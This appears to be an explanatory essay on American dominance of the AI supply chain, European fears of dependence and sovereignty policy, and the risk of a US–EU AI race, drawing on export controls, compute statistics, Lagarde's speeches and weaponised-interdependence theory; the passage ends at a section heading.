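# American dominance in AI, European fear of it, and the risk of a race

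## The claim, the actors and the layers of the AI supply chain

American firms design most of the world's advanced AI chips, supply most of the cloud computing that Europeans rent, and build most of the frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. European hospitals, ministries and companies buy from them, often because no European supplier offers an equal product. European politicians have long discussed this as lost business, and now also discuss it as a danger, because the American government can order American firms to stop supplying foreigners, as it did in June 2026.

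"Europe" in this debate usually means the European Union (EU) and its 27 member states. The United Kingdom left the EU in 2020 and makes its own AI policy, though it buys from the same American firms.

The claim is that American dominance in AI frightens Europeans, that frightened Europeans compete, that Americans respond, and that both end up building AI faster and less carefully than they otherwise would. All five steps can be improbable together even though each sounds plausible. If each had an 80% chance of holding, independently of the others, all five would hold about one time in three. It therefore helps to set out what each step requires.

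1. The United States leads in AI. The lead has to cover things that other countries need, and it has to last. A lead of six months in models, with free copies of similar quality close behind, gives far less power than a lead of ten years in chip design.
2. Europe depends on the United States for AI. This takes more than an American lead. Europeans must be unable to switch suppliers quickly at a bearable cost, and Americans must not need something from Europe just as badly.
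3. Europeans fear how Washington may use that dependence. People with influence over policy have to hold the fear, and it has to concern American conduct, which is a different worry from slow growth or Chinese competition. An unfounded fear can still move policy.
4. The fear produces competitive policy. European governments must do something they would not have done anyway for the sake of jobs, and it must aim at catching up with American AI or displacing it. A hospital that signs up a second supplier is answering the same fear without racing anyone.
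5. Washington replies in a way that starts the cycle again. American officials have to care what Europe does, and have to be reacting to Europe more than to China. If they replied with firm guarantees of supply, the cycle would stop.

Scholars of international relations call this kind of loop a security dilemma, in which steps that one state takes for its own safety make another feel less safe and respond in kind. Even a complete loop would not necessarily make AI more dangerous, since the only result might be two sets of data centres where one would have been enough.

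### What a French hospital's assistant runs on

An AI service depends on a supply chain with five layers: energy, chips, data centres and cloud, models, and the applications people use. Montpellier University Hospital, in the south of France, shows how they fit together. Its staff have a tool called ERIOS Assistant, which writes explanatory documents for patients, turns clinical notes into structured data and finds patients who could join a research study. Microsoft's *CHU Montpellier* (2025) describes the set-up, but it is a customer story meant to sell Microsoft's cloud, so it is more reliable about where each part runs than about how much the hospital gains.

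Suppose a doctor asks the assistant for a leaflet. The request starts in an application that the hospital's digital health centre developed. The application passes the text to GPT-4o, a model from the American company OpenAI. The model runs on Azure, Microsoft's cloud, although the hospital keeps local servers for testing. Microsoft does not name the chips that Azure uses here, but an American firm probably designed them and a factory in Taiwan or South Korea probably made them. *Sovereign AI* (Singh and Sengupta, 2025) notes that most advanced AI chips are produced this way. The bottom layer is the electricity grid, which powers the chips. The French part of the service is therefore the application at the top and the patients' data.

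The public hospitals around Rouen, in Normandy, instead chose Live Intelligence, a platform they intend for 15,000 health workers. Orange Business, a branch of the French telecoms company Orange, hosts it in France, and Orange sells it as an answer to the health sector's need for sovereignty. But its models include OpenAI's, Anthropic's and Google's alongside those of the French firms Mistral and LightOn, according to Fierce Network's *Orange creates internal AI cloud for employees, sells to businesses, too*. A customer who wants the sovereign option has to pick an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run on their own machines. In another announcement, Orange Business promotes the platform's use of processors and software from the American chip designer Nvidia.

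| Layer | Montpellier's ERIOS Assistant | Live Intelligence, Rouen's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Application | The hospital's own centre, with Microsoft's tools | Orange Business |
| Model | OpenAI's GPT-4o | A menu of American, French and open-weight models |
| Data centres and cloud | Microsoft Azure, plus local test servers | Data centres in France |
| Chips | Very probably American designs | Nvidia |

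Losing a supplier would have different effects at different layers. If OpenAI had to withdraw its model, Montpellier's assistant would stop that day, unless the hospital had another model ready. If Nvidia had to stop selling to France, Rouen's platform would keep running on the chips it already has, but Orange would have trouble expanding or replacing them later. Neither hospital's choice is much of a guide to what staff do on their own initiative. In *Données de santé*, a written question of July 2026, the French member of parliament Sandrine Rousseau gave a figure of 600,000 monthly connections to ChatGPT at the university hospital in Nancy.

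Frost, Rishabh and Shreeti (2026), economists at the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, divide the chain a little differently in *Global giants in the AI supply chain*. They leave out energy and add a layer for data and data tools. Only one of the twenty AI firms they rank as the world's largest is from the EU, the Dutch company ASML, which makes the machines that print circuits onto advanced chips. ASML works in a single layer, while the big American firms work in most or all of them. A European customer who leaves one American product therefore often ends up using another.

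### Who acts

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes EU laws, which the European Parliament and the member states' governments amend and adopt. The member states also control most public money and buy most of what the public sector uses. The White House sets the direction of US AI policy, and the Commerce Department writes and enforces export controls, the legal limits on supplying goods, software or technology to foreign countries or persons. The American laboratories, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build frontier models. The hyperscalers, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, run cloud data centres on the largest scale. European firms include the model developer Mistral, ASML, and cloud companies such as Scaleway and OVHcloud, which are far smaller than their American rivals.

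Most of these actors were involved in the events of June 2026. On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter placing its two most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, under export controls, as Axios reported in *Scoop* (2026). The controls covered every location outside the United States and every foreign person in the country. Anthropic said it could comply only by cutting off all customers, including Americans. The EU then held talks with the White House to seek access, according to The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026). The cut-off lasted a couple of weeks.

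The European Commission presented its "tech sovereignty" package, which includes a proposed Cloud and AI Development Act, on 3 June, nine days before the letter. The Anthropic ban therefore cannot have caused the package, though it may have helped it along. Parliament debated the package on 16 June, and by then *Europe advances digital sovereignty* (2026), an account from AK Europa, the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, could cite the ban as a sign of the risk, alongside American sanctions on judges of the International Criminal Court.

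### Dependence, sovereignty and autonomy

A buyer depends on a foreign supplier only if it cannot replace that supplier quickly at a bearable cost. France's Health Data Hub, a national store of health records, is a useful test because it is replacing its supplier. The government put it on Microsoft Azure in 2019 without a competitive tender. Leo Marchandon reported for Reuters in April 2026 that France's data watchdog had refused to approve a permanent transfer of the full dataset, citing the reach of American law, and that the hub had now picked Scaleway, with the new platform due between late 2026 and early 2027. France can leave Microsoft in this case, but the move followed years of dispute, is expected to take most of a year, and covers only one layer of the supply chain for one institution.

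Technological sovereignty is the ability to use and govern key technologies without another state being able to prevent it. The Commission defines it more broadly in *European Tech Sovereignty, accompanied by an EU Open Source Strategy* (2026), as Europe's ability to "develop, control and scale" critical technologies while reducing strategic dependencies, and denies that this means isolation, protectionism or decoupling. *The Great AI Game*, from the Austrian Institute for International Affairs (oiip), defines AI sovereignty much more strictly, as autonomous control over every layer of the chain. By that standard, no European country has it or will soon, and the United States probably does not either, given where its chips come from.

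Singh and Sengupta treat sovereignty as a matter of degree, and they write the trade-off down as a planning problem. A government chooses a level of openness *O* between 0 (no foreign involvement) and 1. Openness brings benefits of *g* ln(1 + *kO*), which rise more and more slowly, and an exposure cost of *pO*, which rises steadily. Here *g* and *k* set the size of the benefits. If *α* is the weight the government puts on sovereignty and *λ* is its sensitivity to risk, their condition for the best choice works out to

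*O* = (1 − *α*)*g* / (*λp*) − 1/*k*,

as long as the result lies between 0 and 1. A government that becomes twice as nervous doubles *λ*, which halves the first term. It closes up, although the danger *p* is the same as before.

Singh and Sengupta's model shows fear changing policy, but it does not show a race. Nervousness affects only openness. The way the government splits its fixed budget among data, computing, models and local norms does not depend on *λ*. The model also has only one government, so no foreign government can respond. To show fear leading to a race, one would have to add both a decision to build more and a rival who reacts to it.

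Strategic autonomy is the oldest and broadest of these terms. The European Parliament's *EU strategic autonomy 2013-2023* defines it as the EU's capacity to act without depending on other countries in strategically important areas, from defence to the economy. Technological sovereignty is roughly the same idea applied to technology.

### Three contests that people call a race

An AI race is a competition in which each side speeds up, and may accept more risk, because it expects the other to gain from being first. People use the term for at least three contests, some of which fit this definition better than others.

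One kind of race is a contest to build the most capable AI first. The concern about risk fits this kind best, because a laboratory or state has an obvious reason to skimp on testing if it believes that whoever gets there first will keep a decisive advantage.

Another race is for market share, and it is the one that White House officials have described most plainly. Sriram Krishnan, a senior AI adviser there, said that in the race with China "the metric is market share", meaning the share of the world that uses American chips, models and applications (Axios, *How the White House defines the AI race with China*, 2025). His colleague David Sacks said that if American technology made up, say, 80% of global compute (the processing capacity used to train and run AI models) in five years, that would be winning (MeriTalk, *Sacks Lays Out How US Can Win AI Race, Warns of Repercussions*).

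The contest over rules is about whose laws and technical standards everyone else will follow. The Commission lists leadership in setting standards as one of four requirements for technological sovereignty. Speed matters somewhat here too, but regulating first does not make any model more powerful.

A single policy can help in one contest and hurt in another. At the event where Krishnan spoke, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that selling American chips to China defeats its own purpose, because the chips help improve Chinese models. Krishnan replied that the sales take revenue from Chinese chipmakers such as Huawei, which slows them down. The June 2026 ban poses the same problem with Europe. It may have protected a dangerous capability, but Axios, in *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026), pointed out that it also risked discouraging foreign governments and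 companies from building their future on American AI. Likewise, a European rule that steers public contracts to European cloud firms takes market share from Microsoft without bringing Europe any closer to a frontier model. An American official who cares about market share will see that rule as competition, while one who cares only about capability has little reason to.

### From Saint-Malo to January 2025

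The European idea of autonomy began in defence policy. IRIS (2021), a French institute for international affairs, traces it to the Saint-Malo declaration of 4 December 1998, in which France and Britain called for an EU able to act on its own in international crises. The European Parliament's briefing describes how the term's meaning later changed. From 2013 to 2016 it still referred mainly to security and defence. Between 2017 and 2019, amid Brexit, the first Trump presidency and a more assertive China, it came to mean defending European interests in a hostile world. The pandemic of 2020 turned attention to foreign supply chains, and since 2021 the idea has spread to nearly every area of EU policy. So when AI entered the debate, participants already had a vocabulary for discussing autonomy and were used to looking for dependencies.

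Ian Hogarth, a British technology investor, coined the term "AI nationalism" in 2018. His *AI Nationalism* predicted that progress in machine learning would set off an arms race between states, which would in turn speed up AI. He used "arms race" mostly as a metaphor for a contest in which what you build is worth more the further ahead of a rival you are. His main example was DeepMind, the London laboratory that Google bought in 2014 for £400 million. He thought Britain would have been better off if DeepMind had stayed independent. He also quoted the investor Kai-Fu Lee's forecast that countries without big AI companies would become economic dependents of America or China.

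Much of this has held up, with two exceptions that matter for Europe. Hogarth argued that Germany or Britain could in theory compete head to head, because even the leading companies' computing costs, then hundreds of millions of dollars, were small next to government budgets. That argument no longer works, since AI-related investment had reached about 4.9% of American GDP by 2025, according to Frost and colleagues. He also listed nine things states might do to advance their interests in AI, from research grants to nationalisation, but did not include forbidding a domestic champion to sell to allies.

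Hogarth disliked where he thought things were heading. He wanted AI to become a global public good, and he supported some protection of national firms in smaller countries to give those countries a say until then. In *The Age of AI Nationalism and Its Effects* (2024), Susan Aaronson makes a distinction that his essay leaves unclear, between policies that build up domestic AI and policies that hamper the production or trade of foreign AI, intentionally or not. She calls only the second kind "AI nationalism". Much of the argument over European policy is about which kind a given measure is.

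In September 2024 Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, delivered a report on European competitiveness commissioned by the European Commission. The Commission cites its finding that more than 80% of the digital products, services, infrastructure and intellectual property the EU uses come from suppliers outside the EU. Those suppliers include Asian as well as American firms, so the figure does not measure dependence on the United States. The report also predates Donald Trump's return to office, and its main concern was Europe's slow growth. Any estimate of how much fear of Washington shaped later European AI policy therefore has to exclude what that concern would have produced anyway.

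Trump returned to office in January 2025. Earlier that month, he had refused to rule out using force to gain control of Greenland, a territory of EU member Denmark. By March, *Strategic Autonomy, Anyone?* (2025), from the Stockholm institute ISDP, was describing a more confrontational American administration and a revival of the autonomy debate. Fortune's *David Sacks warns America could lose the AI race because of pessimism* (2026) recounts that the new administration removed AI regulations and spoke of global dominance. Its early policy on chip exports, however, was looser than the Biden administration's. In its last days, the Biden administration had issued the "AI diffusion rule", which would have curbed exports of advanced chips to much of the world, including several EU members. MeriTalk reports that Trump announced in May 2025 that he would rescind the rule.

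## Where the American lead in AI comes from

American firms design most of the good AI chips, which is the only reason the US government could consider rationing them to its own allies. Nvidia's chips make up over 60% of the world's AI compute, according to Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2026*. Google and Amazon, which design chips for their own data centres, supply much of the rest, and China's Huawei has a small but growing share. No European firm designs AI chips on a comparable scale.

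### The lead, input by input

Stanford HAI estimates that the world's AI computing capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, to the equivalent of 17.1 million H100s (a 2022 Nvidia chip that analysts use as a unit). The research group Epoch AI uses customs records to trace which countries the chips go to, which is possible because factories in Taiwan package almost all advanced AI chips. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that 72% of global compute has gone to the United States since 2022. The American share of new compute reached 78% in the first half of 2026, according to the Taiwanese journalist 何 (2026), in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*.

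| Measure | Date | United States | China | Europe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance of known clusters (Epoch AI) | May 2025 | About 75% | 15% | Germany and France marginal |
| Compute acquired since 2022 (Bogaart and colleagues) | November 2026 | 72% | About 10% | – |
| New compute (何) | First half of 2026 | 78% | – | – |
| Compute hosted (Lagarde, in Stan) | September 2026 | About 75% | – | 5% |

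The American share is about three-quarters in each estimate, though Lagarde's figure may well come from Epoch too. China's apparent fall from 15% to 10% may only reflect the change of method. 何 adds that China has about 18% of the world's AI chips by number, so the average chip there is roughly half as powerful as the average chip elsewhere. Applying Lagarde's percentages to Stanford's total gives the United States about 13 million H100-equivalents and Europe fewer than one million.

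European cloud providers more than tripled their revenue in Europe between 2017 and 2024, but the European market grew sixfold, to €61 billion. Their share fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022 and then stayed there, according to Synergy Research Group's *European Cloud Providers' Local Market Share Now Holds Steady at 15%* (2025). Amazon, Microsoft and Google together had 70% of the market in July 2025. SAP and Deutsche Telekom, the largest European providers, had 2% each.

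Money is harder to compare because the published totals cover different things. Lagarde (2025), in *The transformative power of AI*, put global corporate investment in AI at $252 billion over a year. In February 2026 Amazon told investors it would spend about $200 billion on capital projects that year, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, planned to spend $175 billion to $185 billion. Stanford's 2025 survey put private investment in AI companies in 2024, including venture capital, at $109 billion for the United States, $9 billion for China and $4.5 billion for the United Kingdom.

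Europe is much less short of researchers. The EU has somewhat over a fifth of the world's researchers, according to UNESCO, the United Nations' education and science agency, which is well above its share of the world's population. That figure covers every field. For AI, the think tank MacroPolo found that 42% of the researchers with papers accepted in 2022 at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, worked in the United States and 28% in China. China's share had been 11% three years earlier, so the 2022 figure may understate its current share.

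The United States produced 59 notable AI models in 2025 and China 35, while France and the United Kingdom produced one each. Income Magazine's *Christine Lagarde spune că Europa riscă să finanțeze boom-ul AI în SUA* reports that Lagarde took these numbers from Stanford's survey. The British figure presumably looks low partly because Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London, has an American owner. In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score.

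American companies also lead when models are ranked by training compute. On 2 December 2026 Our World in Data listed OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra first, with about 9.4 × 10²⁶ calculations, and the top seven models all came from OpenAI, xAI, Meta or Google. About half of the notable models in the underlying database, including many of the newest leading ones, have no compute figure, so the order within the top group is uncertain. Anthropic is probably absent from that group because of missing data.

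### How the lead feeds itself

These inputs reinforce one another, most clearly at OpenAI and Anthropic. Epoch AI found that both have gained revenue and investment so quickly that they can add compute faster than the world as a whole. The hyperscalers can also pay for compute with profits from older businesses, such as search, advertising and online retail, so the loop partly predates the sale of chatbots. European companies had no such profits to start from, because Europe "largely missed out on the first digital revolution", as Lagarde said in Geneva in August 2026 (Euronews, 2026).

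Laboratories then use this compute to build better models. A model with more adjustable numbers, trained on more data, generally makes smaller errors. A laboratory with more chips can also test more ideas each month and let a finished model work longer on each answer. According to Our World in Data, the compute used to build notable models has grown about 4.3-fold a year since 2010.

Better models bring more users, and having more users makes it easier to recover the cost of training. Lagarde noted in another speech that the largest training runs cost close to $1 billion, while deploying a trained model costs relatively little. To recover $1 billion, a company with 100 million paying customers needs $10 from each, while one with 5 million needs $200. European customers help pay for the next American models. The EU makes up a fifth of the global AI market, and leading American technology companies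 earn around a quarter of their revenue in Europe, according to The Brussels Times' *ECB chief warns shifting economy defies forecasts amid AI and trade turmoil*.

Researchers come for the chips as well as the pay, since many experiments need a large cluster. Good staff and growing sales attract more investment, which pays for more compute.

The loop also runs fast. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, doubling every nine months (You, *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*). At that rate, if a company buys the same amount of computing power each quarter for two years, its share of new compute falls to about a sixth of what it was.

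The loop has weak points, though. A model's quality depends only loosely on compute. Stanford HAI reports that OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, a small open model from an American research institute, matches xAI's Grok 4 on several tests with nearly 90 times fewer parameters, thanks to careful selection of its training data. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used only 10% to 15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half. A newcomer with money can rent some of the rest. Investors are also paying for profits they expect later, so the loop could reverse if they lost confidence.

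### Where European companies drop out

European companies often get through the early stages. Scale-ups (young firms that have begun to grow quickly) in the EU raise roughly as much as those in San Francisco at first but far less later, according to European Investment Bank research that Lagarde cited in Geneva (*Lagarde says Europe must scale up to revive long-term growth*, Cyprus Mail, 2026). This later shortfall is a particular problem for AI, because developing a frontier model takes the most money after the founders have shown that their idea works.

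According to the Catalan newspaper Ara, Lagarde blamed two barriers that make each other worse. She argued that fragmented markets make growing in Europe less profitable and fragmented finance makes it harder, so fewer firms reach a global size. A company that expands across the EU faces 27 versions of tax, insolvency and employment law, and an investor who wants to fund it faces many of the same differences.

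National borders also weaken competition. Lagarde cited research in which companies reported what share of their domestic competitors were investing in AI. When that share was one percentage point higher, a company's own expected rate of AI investment was about 0.6 points higher. The effect largely stops at the border, so if German manufacturers start buying AI, other German manufacturers tend to follow, but French ones hardly react. This applies mainly to firms that use AI rather than build it, but fewer users at home mean less revenue for European developers.

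Expensive electricity is a handicap for Europe, though perhaps a smaller one than Europeans tend to assume. According to Draghi's 2024 report, European companies pay two to three times American prices for electricity. A chip that costs $30,000 and draws 1.4 kilowatts with cooling uses about 12,000 kilowatt-hours a year. That electricity costs about $1,000 at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour and about $2,450 at 20 cents. Over four years the difference is just under $6,000, or a fifth of the price of the chip. Companies can avoid part of this cost by building where power is cheap, and most European AI compute is in the Nordic countries, according to Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*.

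Delay is probably worse than expensive power. In 2019, Amsterdam and a neighbouring municipality stopped allowing new data centres for a year because they were straining land and the electricity grid. Such a delay does more harm in AI than in most industries. If a data centre opens two years late, then at the growth rate above, the rest of the world is by then adding six times as much compute each quarter as when the owner planned the site.

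Europe 2031, a group that writes scenarios of Europe's future with AI, forecasts that European AI compute will grow about 60% a year, from about 2 gigawatts at the end of 2026 to almost 21 gigawatts by 2031, with 37% of it in France. European compute would match the recent growth of world compute only if chips also did twice as much work per watt every year, and they do not improve that fast. The group expects the rest of the world outside the United States and China to overtake Europe. It also assumes that developers will mostly complete the projects they have announced, which slow permits and grid connections could prevent.

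Some of the companies that overcome these obstacles then leave Europe or are sold. Draghi's report found that close to 30% of the "unicorns" (start-ups worth over $1 billion) founded in Europe between 2008 and 2021 moved their headquarters abroad, mostly to the United States. DeepMind stayed in London but belongs to Google. AMD, an American chip designer, bought the Finnish laboratory Silo AI in 2024 for about $665 million. European companies also buy start-ups, on a smaller scale. Mistral now owns Emmi AI, a start-up from Linz in Austria (Ecker, 2026, *Lagarde in Wien*).

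### Lagarde on European savings

Lagarde summarised the financial side of this in a speech in Vienna on 14 September 2026, which the ECB published as *A new age of capital* (2026). She compared the present with the years before 1873, when European savings financed American railways. She said that euro area households now have about €440 billion in American technology companies, and that Europeans save €1.4 trillion a year, which goes abroad because Europe lacks deep financial markets. Catching up in data centres and chips would take up to €600 billion over ten years. These figures are in News.at's *Lagarde und Van der Bellen fordern Kapitalmarktunion für KI* (2026). Not all of the €1.4 trillion can be going abroad, since European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said in August that €10 trillion of household savings sat in bank accounts.

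She said Europeans also pay through interest rates. American technology giants borrow to build data centres, which pushes up long-term interest rates in the United States. European rates largely follow American ones, so European governments and companies pay more to borrow whether or not they use AI.

The €440 billion is "financing" only in a loose sense. Most euro area investors hold these shares through funds, and ECB analysts point out that households may not know how much of their money depends on a few companies. When a fund buys Nvidia shares on the stock exchange, the money goes to the seller. Nvidia gains only indirectly, because a high share price makes it easier to raise capital and to pay staff in shares. Much of the total also comes from shares rising in value. In an analysis of euro area funds' American shares, the ECB (2026) attributed only about 30% of the change in holdings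 to net purchases. The interest-rate effect may cost Europe more directly.

Many American railways defaulted after the crash of 1873, and their European creditors lost money while the track stayed in America. If AI shares crashed in a similar way, European households would bear part of the loss, and the data centres would still be in the United States.

Based on Lagarde's numbers, Europe appears to have enough savings to close the gap. Spread over ten years, €600 billion is €60 billion a year, or about 4% of what Europeans save annually. But other sectors need that money too. Xinhua's *Lagarde calls for greater household investment to support Europe's economy* (2026) reports that on 2 December Lagarde cited an estimate that defence, AI, clean energy and electricity grids together could need almost €1.2 trillion more a year until 2031. That is most of Europe's annual saving. She added that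 only about a third of euro area consumers invest in shares, compared with nearly two-thirds of Americans.

Her remedy is a single European capital market, which would make it easier for a Spanish saver to fund a German data centre. But the saver may keep investing in Microsoft, because a single market would not by itself make the data centre a better investment.

Lagarde wanted the money for more than growth. She said rapid adoption of AI could raise euro area productivity by up to 4% over a decade, a gain Europe could in principle get from American models. But in her view Europe also needs "sufficiently powerful" models running on European infrastructure, because a trade partner could otherwise threaten to withdraw access during talks on tariffs or digital taxes. She said Europe already has too few data centres to meet its own demand, and that the shortfall will grow more than sixfold within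 a decade on current trends.

### Capital, public research or regulation

American public money mattered early on. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, paid for AI research from the 1960s, long before companies would, and a grant from the National Science Foundation supported the Stanford project in which two students developed Google's search engine. Other countries paid for important work too. Geoffrey Hinton's group in Toronto had Canadian public support when it built AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition system that set off the present boom. In 1997, Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber, working in Munich and Lugano, published a design for neural networks with memory that speech and translation software later relied on.

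Google bought Hinton's company in 2013, a year before it bought DeepMind. Public research explains why several countries had AI companies to buy, but market size and capital better explain why the buyer was American. These explanations are connected, because earlier public funding helped create Google.

Many American officials and European founders also attribute the American lead to European regulation. Martin Kocher, who heads Austria's central bank, made a mild version of this argument at the event where Lagarde spoke, saying that regulation should do more to encourage innovation. Some evidence supports the argument. Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman (2021) compared venture investment before and after the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, took effect in May 2018, and found that investment in young EU technology firms fell relative to investment in their American counterparts.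 Large companies can also absorb legal costs more easily than small ones, so a rule that treats everyone alike may still favour Google over a start-up.

Regulation is probably not the main cause of the American lead. The AI Act came into force in August 2024, after European cloud providers had lost half of their market share and American companies had taken the lead in language models. The United Kingdom, which is outside the AI Act, had one notable model in 2025, as did France. But the United Kingdom has kept data protection rules much like the GDPR, so this comparison tests only the effect of the AI Act. American companies also have to follow European law when they sell in Europe, and they still dominate there.

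The claim is stronger if "regulation" means 27 different sets of national rules, because these shrink the market a European company can easily reach. But that is much the same as Lagarde's claim, and the remedy would be common European rules rather than fewer rules. On the evidence above, market size and capital explain most of the American lead, and strict rules explain a smaller part at most.

### Limits of the American lead

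The lead is weakest in manufacturing. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet light machines that chipmakers need for the finest circuits, and the German companies Zeiss and Trumpf supply the mirrors and lasers. Lagarde cited ASML as an example of how Europe could make itself indispensable in AI supply chains. Sabine Herlitschka, who runs the Austrian branch of the German chipmaker Infineon, said that Europe should not shy away from showing such strengths. But withholding the machines would take effect more slowly than cutting off access to an AI model, because factories would keep the machines they already have. The machines are also partly American, since ASML makes their light source in San Diego.

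The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip, and most of the fast memory used with those chips comes from South Korea. An interruption in Taiwan would hit Nvidia's American customers first, since they buy the most. No region could easily do without the others. Lagarde cited an estimate that building self-sufficient chip supply chains in each major region would take more than $1 trillion of investment and raise prices by 35% to 65%.

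The American lead also depends on researchers from abroad. Among the NeurIPS researchers whom MacroPolo found at American institutions in 2022, 38% came from China and 37% from the United States. Those from abroad could leave, and stricter American visa rules or better offers elsewhere would encourage them to.

In late 2026, the best American models were only some months ahead of the best open-weight models, which are Chinese. Bogaart and colleagues describe a controlled test in which one of these Chinese models, Z.ai's GLM 5.3, used security fixes that had not yet reached users to build working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser, for about $1,000 each. A European company can download a model of this quality, and no American order can then switch it off. But the company still needs chips to run it, and those will most likely be Nvidia's.

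## How dependence gives Washington leverage

Nvidia and OpenAI want to sell chips and subscriptions to Europeans. The American lead in AI becomes political power only when the US government can make such companies monitor their foreign customers or stop serving them. *Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) explains when a government can do that. The paper is about banks and the internet, but much of its theory also applies to AI.

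### Hubs and what governments do with them

In many international networks, most traffic passes through a few hubs. SWIFT, a Belgian company, runs the messaging system that banks use to arrange transfers. A bank gains most by joining the system that other banks already use, so each new member makes SWIFT more attractive to the next. A bank that comes to dislike SWIFT gains little by leaving on its own, because its partners still use it. Businesses built hubs like this because they were efficient, and governments later found that they could use them for leverage.

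A government with power over a hub can collect information from whatever passes through it. Farrell and Newman call this the "panopticon effect", after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which one guard could watch every inmate. The government can also stop others from using the hub, or punish them for using it, which is the "chokepoint effect". In November 2018 SWIFT suspended several Iranian banks after the United States reimposed sanctions on Iran. SWIFT is in Belgium and the EU opposed those sanctions, but SWIFT risked American penalties if it kept serving the banks.

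This kind of power has three conditions:

1. There is a hub within the government's reach, either on its territory or in the hands of a company that must obey its laws.
2. The government has legal authority over the hub, meaning laws and agencies that can compel it to act.
3. The target has no quick substitute.

The theory explains some failures as well as successes. SWIFT is based in the EU, but the EU has no agency like the US Treasury's sanctions office, so it has controlled SWIFT only when all its member states agreed. Oil has no comparable hub, since a buyer refused by one seller can usually go to another.

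In 2019 Farrell and Newman judged that the United States could watch internet traffic but could not cut other countries off from American internet companies. Watching was easy because so much of the traffic ran through American firms. Michael Hayden, a former director of the National Security Agency, said, "This is a home game for us." Farrell and Newman thought Washington lacked the institutions to cut countries off, and several administrations had also believed that an open internet served American interests. Their judgement about cutting countries off became outdated in June 2026, at least for AI.

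AI differs from SWIFT in a way that weakens Washington's leverage. A bank that loses SWIFT loses contact with other banks, whereas a hospital that loses OpenAI's model can still exchange records with other hospitals and may be able to switch to another model. The hospital's position is closer to ordinary dependence on a foreign supplier, which Farrell and Newman treat as an older and simpler source of power. Washington's leverage through AI therefore depends largely on how good the available substitutes are.

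### Data in American hands

In 2013 American investigators obtained a warrant for emails that Microsoft kept in Dublin. Microsoft refused, arguing that an American warrant did not reach Ireland. Congress settled the matter in 2018 with the CLOUD Act. In criminal investigations, providers under American jurisdiction must now hand over data they control, wherever it is stored. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets intelligence agencies require American providers to help them collect the communications of foreigners abroad, without a separate warrant for each person.

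Under the EU's GDPR, however, a foreign court's order is not enough on its own to justify handing over personal data. The Next Web's *Europe's cloud dependency is a political risk, not just a technical one* says American cloud companies may therefore have to choose between breaching European law to obey an American warrant and facing American penalties for refusing it. In 2020 the EU's Court of Justice struck down the main legal arrangement for sending personal data to the United States, because of American surveillance. The EU and the United States agreed on a replacement in 2023, but the CLOUD Act and section 702 remained in force.

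Amazon, Microsoft and Google now sell "sovereign" cloud services in Europe. Amazon has set up a German company to run its version, Microsoft restricts the flow of data out of the EU, and Google works with European partners. These arrangements change where the data is stored and who handles it day to day. According to The Next Web, they do not remove the exposure to US law, because the parent companies are still American.

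Encryption partly solves the problem for stored data. If a hospital encrypts its files and keeps the key, its cloud provider can hand over only scrambled text. This does not work well for AI, because a model generally has to read a question to answer it. Some providers also keep the questions. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company stored Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days so that it could investigate attempts to bypass the model's safeguards. This was a sensible safety measure, but it also meant that a European customer's text could be within reach of an American order for a month.

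American authorities have these powers, but it is much less clear how often they use them against European institutions. In June 2025 a Microsoft executive told the French Senate under oath that he could not guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to American authorities without French consent, though he added that this had not happened. But documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 showed American agencies collecting foreigners' data on a very large scale, through American companies and sometimes without the companies' knowledge. European governments had mixed interests in this, because they relied on the United States to share some of what it collected.

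The United States easily meets the first two of the three conditions. American firms hold most of the European cloud market, and the necessary laws are in place. Substitutes exist, but switching to them takes time, as France's Health Data Hub found. For Washington, surveillance has an advantage over cutting off access because the target may never notice it and so has less reason to leave.

### Sanctions and the prosecutor's email

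In February 2025 President Trump authorised sanctions on people working for the International Criminal Court in The Hague, which had issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu. The court's chief prosecutor, Karim Khan, was the first target. American companies need permission to provide services to anyone under these sanctions. In May 2025 the Associated Press reported that Khan had lost access to his Microsoft email account and moved to Proton, a Swiss provider.

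Many Europeans took this to mean that Microsoft had cut off the court on Trump's orders. Microsoft said that it had been in contact with the court throughout the process that led to the sanctioned official's disconnection, and that it never stopped or suspended its services to the court itself. The two versions are compatible, since one person can lose an account while several hundred colleagues keep theirs. Microsoft's statement does not specify whether its own staff or the court's technicians closed the account.

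On either version, American sanctions reached the inbox of a British lawyer working in the Netherlands through his office's software supplier. Washington did not need to send Microsoft a special order, because sanctions law requires companies to work out for themselves what they may no longer do. The penalties are heavy enough that a cautious company will stop early.

Khan had a substitute for his email within days, but a whole institution takes longer to switch. In October 2025 the court was reportedly replacing Microsoft's office software with openDesk, a German product. The law in this case would also apply if a person under sanctions used an American AI model.

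### Chips and the AI Diffusion Rule

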